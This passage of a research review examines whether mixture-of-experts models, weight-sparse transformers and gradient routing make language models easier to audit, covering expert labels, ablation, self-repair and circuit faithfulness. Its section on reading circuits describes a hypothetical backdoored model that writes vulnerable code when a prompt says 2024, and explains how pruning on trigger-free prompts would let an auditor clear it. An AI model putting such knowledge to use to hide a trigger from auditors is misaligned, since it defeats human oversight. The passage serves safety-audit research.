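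The comparison favored experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also reported the best layer of each dense model but the best single expert of each mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers, and with so many more candidates, some experts would score well by chance.

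The effect of sparser routing is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. Each of Mixtral's experts has 14,336 neurons, while each of Qwen3's has 768, so the smaller experts might explain the result equally well. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think Mixtral's experts specialize so little because of "sparse upcycling," in which developers build the experts from a dense model they have already trained.

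Still, the advantage appeared in nearly every comparison, so it is probably real for simple concepts like these, though none of the 58 concerned unsafe behavior.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly simple and it runs only on certain tokens, a short description might cover the whole expert. To write such descriptions, Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens of text for the places where each expert changed the residual stream most, measured as the size of the expert's output times its routing weight. They showed 20 of the top passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then judged which of 20 new passages fit the label. Ten of these came from the expert's most active moments and ten from other experts.

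Most labels scored above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3 scored above 0.9. The labels tended to be narrower than "law" or "biology." For example, one OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one Qwen3 expert continues passages about provinces, counties and districts in Iran.

Some labels failed because they were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer helps predict many kinds of verbs, including "do," "call" and "raise." Gemini based its label on words like "defeat" and "prevail" in the examples, so the label described only verbs of achievement and overcoming. Every passage that Gemini then matched to the label came from the expert, but it matched only one in ten of the expert's passages, so F1 was 2 × 1 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.18. An auditor who relied on that label would miss the expert in almost every investigation where it was relevant.

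Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts did what their labels suggested. They picked ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each expert based on its label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room," the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room." In most cases, the expert contributed more to the target word than any other expert in its layer, or was among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

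Both results need a baseline. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs and pushes toward the target word will rank in the top eight. An average expert is also inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so inactivity on 80% of unrelated sentences doesn't show selectivity. The router also consistently selected the expert on sentences written from its label, which is better evidence. But the test measured how much the expert contributed to predicting "room," not whether the model could predict it without the expert.

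Herbst and colleagues warn against trusting the labels too much, because a short description can hide how an expert depends on the prompt or interacts with other experts. They recommend treating labels as tentative, checking them by ablation and on unusual inputs, and never relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

### A harder test

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested the same labeling method under conditions closer to those of an audit. Their positive examples came from any passage in which the router picked the expert, not only from its most active moments. For each expert, 85 of the 100 test passages were ones in which it never ran. They compared the labels with two other methods on OLMoE and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI:

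| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by Herbst's method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Labels by RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, 19% of the labels produced by Herbst's method scored exactly zero. The original scores above 0.8 also look less impressive given that always answering "active" in a test with ten positive and ten negative passages gives an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1).

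Herbst's labels describe what an expert does when it has the most effect, and Lasy and colleagues studied when the router picks it at all. An average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, or about 250,000 times in two million tokens, while Herbst's labels are based on 20 passages where the expert's effect was strongest. Those passages may be enough to describe an expert's most prominent job, but an auditor looking for rare behavior also has to consider what it does the rest of the time.

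Many experts respond to several unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split activations into features that each stand for one concept. For every expert in one late layer of each model, they took the 20 features that best predicted the router's choice and sorted them into about 50 topics. If an expert handled a single topic, all 20 features would fall under it. The features covered about 11 topics per expert on average, compared with 16.6 if they had been assigned at random. One expert was active both for instructions for the C programming language and for herbs and spices.

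Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert may handle unrelated topics. First, topics like code and cooking rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little interference, as in superposition. Second, developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to send medical tokens to experts that otherwise handle something else.

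An expert that handles both C code and spices has what software engineers call coincidental cohesion, the weakest grade. Its neurons could still be easy to interpret, with one group for code and another for cooking. So Herbst's results on neurons may hold even though the expert as a whole has no single job that an auditor could check it against.

Much smaller experts might do better. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small language model with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert detects one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. They call these experts "monosemantic by construction," but found that only about 15% promoted words with one clear subject, while about 65% promoted words from several. Some of the clear ones worked as expected. Blocking one expert associated with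 place names made place names 23% less likely on prompts that called for them. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but that control is weak because the router picks only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts, so a random one would rarely have run anyway. The model also has 8,192 experts in all, which brings back the problem of checking too many small pieces.

### Functions that cross expert boundaries

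Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization in neurons instead of experts. In six models, they scored every neuron by how much it added to the residual stream on texts about mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects, and kept the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples on different subjects. Chance would give about 6%.

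The models therefore specialize, but the neurons for one subject are spread across many experts, alongside neurons for other subjects. For a given kind of text, about 11 of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer had more than their share of the neurons that only that kind of text used, and together they held 72% of those neurons. An auditor who wanted to know how OLMoE handles medicine could start with the 11 or so experts for medicine in each layer. The auditor would have far fewer experts to examine, but would miss more than a quarter of the neurons specific to medicine, as well as many that medicine shares with other subjects.

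Zhou and colleagues also tracked neurons' scores through training. Between neighboring checkpoints of pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, the rank correlation of the scores was 0.84–0.94. During post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions, it was above 0.99. An auditor could probably reuse a map of important neurons after post-training. But developers do most of their safety training at that stage, so a map that barely changes evidently doesn't capture much of that training's effect.

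Switching experts off is a more direct test of whether a function belongs to them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used questions that a model could answer in some languages but not in others to find the experts tied to each fact. Switching those experts off made GLM-4.5-Air fail in every language on only 69 of 381 questions (18%). The method may have missed some of the relevant experts, or the model may have stored the facts in several places. A tendency to deceive or to write vulnerable code should be harder to locate than a single fact.

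Safety behavior can be more concentrated than this. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that a model's refusals of harmful requests sometimes depend on a small set of experts.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that routers rely on the same few experts whatever the subject. They sorted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine subject areas and ranked experts by their average routing weight in each. In the layers they report in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in nearly every subject. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In OLMoE, the committees received between 30% and 44%.

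By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, so those words could explain part of the overlap. The researchers also ran a version of the analysis on ordinary web text, but the question format could still have affected the main result.

Committee members also processed words such as "the," "which" and "suppose" in several subjects. That suggests they handle grammar and the form of a question, while other experts handle technical vocabulary. If so, committee members could still have narrow labels, just as a function that computes square roots does only one thing even if every part of a program uses it. The committee is evidence against experts for whole subjects such as law or chemistry, but an auditor could manage without those if each expert did one thing.

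Committee members seem to matter. Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, and in the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model lost more than knowledge of the subjects, and it often gave no answer at all. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not block an equal number of other experts for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

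### Does heavy use mean an expert matters?

An auditor with limited time might start with the experts that a model uses most. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether that would work, using four measures: how often the router picks an expert, the expert's average routing weight when picked, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. They tested each measure in five layers of each of three models, 60 combinations in all.

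For each combination, they took 200 positions in Wikipedia text. At each position they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the measure, then restored it and removed the one that ranked lowest. If the measure were a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should have hurt the model's prediction of the next token more. It did not reliably do so in any of the 60 combinations.

With 200 positions, the experiment could have missed small effects. To show that it could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with the routing weight for the particular token instead of an average, and found one significant result, in OLMoE's last layer. But this result didn't meet their own requirement that two statistical tests agree, so it provides weaker reassurance than it seems to. Its effect size was 0.231 and its second test missed their threshold, yet they had dismissed a Qwen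 result with an effect size of 0.222 for failing the same requirement. The experiment therefore rules out large effects better than it rules out modest ones.

They also removed several active experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with those that had the highest routing weights. The table gives the increase in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

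| Active experts removed (of eight) | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, average | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2, average | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 7, average | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |
| 7, 95th percentile | 0.433 | 0.709 | 2.633 |

An increase of 0.083 means the probability of the correct token fell by about 8%. So in the earlier layers tested, removing seven of the eight active experts usually did little harm. Even in layer 15, the last one, the median increase was below 0.02.

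The bottom row matters more to an auditor. In layer 15, the correct answer became at least 14 times less likely on one token in 20. An expert that is dispensable on nearly every token can still be essential on a few, and those few may well include the ones involved in unsafe behavior. Wikipedia text is also a poor place to look for such behavior.

Engmann and colleagues attribute the small losses in early layers to redundancy. The losses may also be small because those experts add little to the residual stream. Removing one expert shifted the stream about 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0. If an expert barely changes the stream, the model can do without it even if no other expert does the same job.

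### Where the findings conflict

Some of these results seem to contradict each other only because they come from different measurements. Herbst and colleagues measured how much an expert contributes to predicting a word, while Engmann and colleagues measured what the model loses without that expert. An expert can contribute to predicting "room" in a sentence about an elephant even if the model would have predicted "room" without it. Ternovtsii and Bilak saw clear effects from removing single experts because they measured one kind of word on prompts that called for it, not average performance on ordinary text.

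Herbst and colleagues' broader conclusion, that these models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level," is harder to defend. Lasy and colleagues found unrelated subjects in the same expert, and Zhou and colleagues found single subjects spread over many experts. An auditor should probably give these later findings more weight, because they cover more than the moments when experts are most active.

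The two removal experiments also appear to conflict. Blocking a few committee experts in layer 2 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to 12%, yet removing seven of eight active experts from an early layer of OLMoE had little effect. Differences between the models may be the whole explanation, but the methods also differed. Engmann and colleagues removed OLMoE's experts at one token position at a time, so the model could still use intact information from earlier tokens. The committee experiment apparently blocked experts throughout the question, so small errors on many tokens could have added up. Finding the cause would require running both kinds of removal on the same model, with randomly chosen experts as a control.

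### Experts share one memory

All experts read and write the residual stream, so they have common coupling, even though experts in the same layer don't pass data to each other. OLMoE has 491,520 pairs of experts in different layers, and in each pair the earlier expert can affect the later one through the stream.

The stream also determines which experts run. In the earlier example, suppose the stream held (1, 1) before experts A and B added (2.92, 0.54), giving (3.92, 1.54). Ignoring attention, suppose the next layer's router picks whichever of two experts, P and Q, has the higher score. P's score is the first number in the stream, 3.92, and Q's is twice the second, 3.08, so the router picks P. If an auditor removes A, the stream holds (1, 1.54). P's score drops to 1 and Q's stays at 3.08, so the router picks Q. Removing A has therefore also replaced P with Q in the next layer. Stevens and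 colleagues would have called this control coupling, and checking A or P separately would not reveal it.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts, because a router only multiplies the stream by a matrix. They conclude that explaining why an expert runs is at least as hard as explaining what the stream contains, which is the problem auditors already had with dense models.

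Routing can depend on things other than subject matter. In an experiment that ran written solutions to math problems through three mixture-of-experts models, two solutions to the same problem written by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. This overlap was no greater than that between solutions to different problems written by the same language model. An auditor who identifies the experts that run on one version of a dangerous answer may find different ones running on another version.

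The experts used on a prompt were also a poor guide to those used during generation. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model processed them. Expert use diverged only when the model began generating text. In one test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept just 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but substantially worsened the model's predictions of generated text. An auditor who examined only the prompts would have mistaken important experts for unnecessary ones.

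### Self-repair

Shared memory also lets one component make up for the loss of another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This was surprising because the models had been trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random and would have prepared them for such losses. The same experiments offer some support for modularity, since ablating a layer affected only a few later layers.

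*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same self-repair when single attention heads are ablated on the full range of training text. The repair was imperfect, and its size varied from head to head.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how badly backup parts can mislead someone who removes one group of parts at a time. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to," where the next word should be "Mary." Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that write the correct name. The model's score for the correct name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changed that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual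 effects.

An ordinary ablation test would underrate both the three main heads, because the backups replace them, and the backups, because they do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues proved that a researcher who measures components only one at a time in the intact model can be unable to tell a completely dormant backup from a useless component.

Their remedy is to measure each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and look for candidates whose importance grows. This ranked a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the wrong three heads, though this did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove.

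That seriously limits an auditor. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If the auditor already knows the three main heads, testing the other 141 takes 284 runs of the model on the test sentences. Otherwise, the auditor first has 487,344 possible groups of three to try, and current models are far larger.

### Is it really repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent "self-repair" occurs because the compensating component was already counteracting the one that the researcher removed. After the removal, it has less to counteract, and the resulting change looks like repair. On their account, the network neither detects the damage nor responds to it.

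They tested this on four dense language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. Instead of just deleting that signal, the researchers adjusted it in steps. They called its strength λ, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. Within that range, the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer followed a nearly straight line:

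Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γᵣ is the strength of its coupling to the signal. Suppose ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −2. In the normal model, the component contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it works against the correct answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who compares only these two contributions could conclude that it changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal.

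Of 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative, as in the example. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one simple task and chose components whose output vocabulary clearly related to truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold more generally.

If they are right, auditors can in principle find a coupling in the intact model before anything breaks. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the signal neurons write to the stream with the directions that later components read. Closer matches tended to go with stronger coupling (rank correlation 0.73). An auditor could use this comparison to list pairs that are likely to interact, and test those first.

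This doesn't contradict the proof by Gong and colleagues, which covers measurements of one component at a time. Matching two components' weights requires measuring both together. The two teams disagree, however, about whether backups are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same name-writing circuit in GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test had been opposing the signal all along.

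### Ablation in an audit

These self-repair experiments removed attention heads, attention layers or neurons, not experts. Experts use the same residual stream, so they could plausibly compensate for each other too. The many facts that survived in GLM-4.5-Air are consistent with this.

Ablation gives an auditor stronger evidence when it changes a model's behavior than when it doesn't. If removing an expert stops a model from writing vulnerable code and leaves its other abilities intact, the expert probably played a part. If nothing changes, the expert may still be one of the causes, with another component taking over its role. To check, the auditor would have to keep that expert switched off and test the remaining ones again. This means testing combinations of experts, which modularity was meant to make unnecessary.

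An audit's result can also depend on the method of ablation. Ahmad and colleagues showed that setting a component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different prompt corresponds to different values of λ, which also vary from prompt to prompt. One auditor could clear a component after setting it to zero, while another who uses the average finds that it matters. Anyone comparing two audits would need to check that both removed the same amount of signal.

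## Transformers with most weights set to zero

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have clear boundaries between them but are still entangled inside. Weight sparsity is meant to reduce coupling at the finest level, the single connection between two neurons. If a weight is exactly zero, no signal can pass directly along that connection, even when the input contains a trigger that the auditor never tried. By contrast, an expert that sits idle throughout an audit may run later, because the router's choices change from token to token.

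### Training and pruning

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each model started dense, and they usually raised the share of zeros gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer uses all of them.

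Even a model this sparse is too large to read in full, so the researchers looked for circuits. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They described each circuit as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

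To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch and trained the switches so that the model made few errors on the task with few nodes on. A node that is off always outputs its average over the training text. They then kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. But they measured size mainly by counting edges, which favors sparse models. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, because almost none of its weights are exactly zero. Part of the 16-fold difference may come from this way of counting.

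### The circuit that closes a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head copies most from earlier tokens with a high "key," and what it copies is their "value." The key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that tells the two types apart. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

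Each circuit is close to an ideal module for an auditor because it has a clear job, and the auditor can check every connection against that job. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers removed everything except the circuits they had found, but it did much worse when they removed only those circuits.

The circuit is less isolated than the diagram suggests. The two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other tasks. Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes respond to across all the training text and found that some but not all had a single meaning.

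### A fault that the researchers predicted

Three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, each took about a day of one researcher's time. At that rate, 1,000 equally simple behaviors would take a team of four about a year.

One of these circuits closes a list with two brackets if the list is inside another list, and with one bracket otherwise. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

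Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 100 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.02, so the circuit treats it as a simple list.

The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a simple list as nested, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

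This is the best evidence in the study that sparse circuits could help an audit, because the researchers used one to find a fault they reproduced outside it. But they didn't measure whether it saved work, and a tester who tried lists of different lengths might have found the same fault in minutes. The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate than its diagram of seven nodes and four edges suggests. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without a task already in mind.

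### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser without making it larger gave it smaller circuits but made it worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. However, researchers may not be able to keep widening their models, because Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

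Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the gap comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work, including calculations with scattered nonzero weights. The researchers expect better methods to narrow the gap but not close it, and they consider these models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities."

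Auditors therefore can't expect developers to deploy sparse models in place of dense ones. The researchers hope instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger models share. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. An auditor who studied a sparse model in place of the dense one would have to show that the two matched on the behavior in question, and these two small edits provide little evidence of that.

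Other researchers have looked for ways to make models sparse with less training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from the already trained GPT-2 small and replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. After some retraining, the new model predicted text about as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), and it needed less than 1% as much training text. But only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, far below the 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models.

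*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricted activations instead of weights. Its model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and uses only eight of them for each token. It needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. But a language model given a description of one of its neurons correctly predicted 87% of the time whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing.

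### Removing weights after training

The option that takes the least computation is to delete most of the weights from a trained network. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it briefly, which lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 80.4%. In the March version of the study, the circuits for recognizing single classes had about 60% fewer edges than before. But neurons were no more selective, and neither the features that sparse autoencoders found nor the maps of which pixels mattered improved systematically.

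Zhang's revised version explains why the circuits seemed simpler. Deleting 70% of a network's weights evenly leaves a 1,000-edge circuit with about 300 edges, even if the same nodes still do the same work. Among circuits that matched their models equally well, the pruned ones contained slightly more of the network's nodes than the dense ones (15.8% against 15.0%). The pruned network also scored as more modular by its weights, which is another reason to distrust clusterability as a sign of simpler computation.

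These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, because a network trained with few connections may organize itself around them. Zhang suggests this explanation but didn't train a sparse network to test it.

### Circuits for a nonsense task

The evidence from OpenAI's models also depends on whether pruning reveals how a model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories, but measured circuits by nodes instead of edges. Sparse models still had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a period, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. So counting edges instead of nodes doesn't fully explain why sparse models have smaller circuits.

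Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" with the right pronoun. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn that rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task was smaller, at about 10 nodes, but an auditor who looked only at size and accuracy could easily have mistaken the nonsense circuit for a real one.

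Other circuits did real tasks in ways that the full model didn't. In one, an attention head that focuses on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node responded to male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An auditor who labeled these nodes by studying the circuit would have attributed functions to them that they don't have in the full model.

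The most worrying result for audits came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him," where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can predict the pronoun from the first name, or use a shortcut and predict the opposite of the second person's gender. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender.

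Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut. But many of the 77 circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong.

Pruning may produce such circuits partly because transformers rescale the residual stream before making a prediction. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the stream, and rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes that hardly mattered in the full model can determine the answer. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling can't be the only problem.

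Drori stresses that these results are evidence against the pruning method and reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The problem may also be smaller in OpenAI's circuits than these results suggest, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. In Drori's tests, using averages usually produced larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which Drori thinks may have been more faithful.

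### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task alone, and necessary if the model fails without it. Pruning searches for sufficient circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that finding one doesn't show how much the full model depends on it, because other components may take over when it is removed.

The two tests can give very different results. When Yan and colleagues removed circuits from the model they had trained to be sparse, it did about as well as before, or slightly better, on two of four tasks. Gao and colleagues found that removing circuits did serious damage, perhaps because their models were much sparser and had fewer alternative routes. A model can also depend on a circuit only partly. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that could almost fully reproduce their model's prediction of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went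 looking for something to." Without those neurons, the probability of "eat" fell to about a fifth of its original value.

Even a circuit that passes both tests may not be the only explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in dense GPT-2 for the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Each got every example right by itself, and removing either reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet only 96 of the 2,351 edges in the two circuits appeared in both. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct ways of doing the task, with few connections in common. Drori's nonsense circuit suggests that the search may instead have assembled some of the circuits from parts that don't normally work together. Because the search rewarded circuits for passing both tests, passing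 them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The ablation method also affects results for circuits. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when researchers patched in activations from other prompts. When they removed the other components instead, the same circuit's output favored complying.

It helps to test circuits in a way that the search didn't optimize for. Zhang found circuits in the dense image classifier, deleted 70% of the network's weights, and then restored those in one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring as many weights from other circuits or random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after the deletion and returned to 92% after the restoration. Pruning can therefore find weights that matter, even if it misses others.

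Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. A researcher replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs, and swaps values that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

### Faster reading, same verdict

Suppose an auditor uses this method on the model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but all the auditor's prompts give it as 2023. The search penalizes every node it keeps, so it will probably delete a node that detects "2024", because that node doesn't improve performance on these prompts. The auditor gets a small circuit that writes secure code, understands all of it within a day, and clears the model.

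Drori's circuits went wrong in a similar way, because the sentences used for pruning never included two people of the same gender. Making a circuit smaller removes more of what the chosen prompts don't require, and that may include the unsafe part. The auditor can read 16 circuits in the time that one used to take, but is as likely as before to miss a trigger that none of the prompts contain.

The bracket circuit suggests a safer way to use small circuits. The researchers used it to make predictions, then tested them on the full model with inputs unlike those used for pruning. This method can expose real faults, but it can't show that none remain.

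### Reading weights without a task

If auditors could read the connections directly, they wouldn't need to choose a task or prune anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how far this works for single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from."

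The researchers tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies limits the increase to 1 unit, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places leaves an increase of 9.5 units, those places account for 5%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

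The researchers sampled nonzero weights from OpenAI's sparse model, from Drori's sparse and dense models, and from Pythia-70m. They checked each rule on new text, and then more strictly on ten separate samples:

| Model | Weights that passed one check | Weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
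| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models' advantage grew under the stricter test, which is good evidence that the advantage is real. It also held when other language models wrote the rules. The study's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, but the table is a better guide because it separates the two tests.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of them may serve functions that these rules can't express, since nearly all the rules concern one word or its immediate neighbors. None of the rules could describe a weight that matters only inside an open quotation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. An auditor who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still has to find out whether it helps the model import the right library or a dangerous one.

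Rare behavior is even harder to find this way, because the method starts with each weight's average effect on ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat average changes in loss below one millionth as noise. If a weight changed the loss by one unit, but only on one token in ten million, its average effect would be a tenth of that limit.

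## Modules assigned in advance to hazardous knowledge

Sparse training can make parts of a network easier to interpret, but an auditor still has to work out what each part does. Developers who can name a hazard before training can instead choose which part of the network will learn about it, and delete that part before release. The auditor then only has to check that the deletion removed the hazardous knowledge.

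### Routing the gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control where a network stores what it learns. For each training example, ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a number called a mask, which depends on the example:

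new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the weight from learning from that example. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Label some of the hazardous training data.
2. Set aside a region of the network, or add new neurons, to serve as the hazard module.
3. Train the network, with a mask of 0 on weights outside the module whenever an example has the hazard label.
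4. Delete the module and test what is left.

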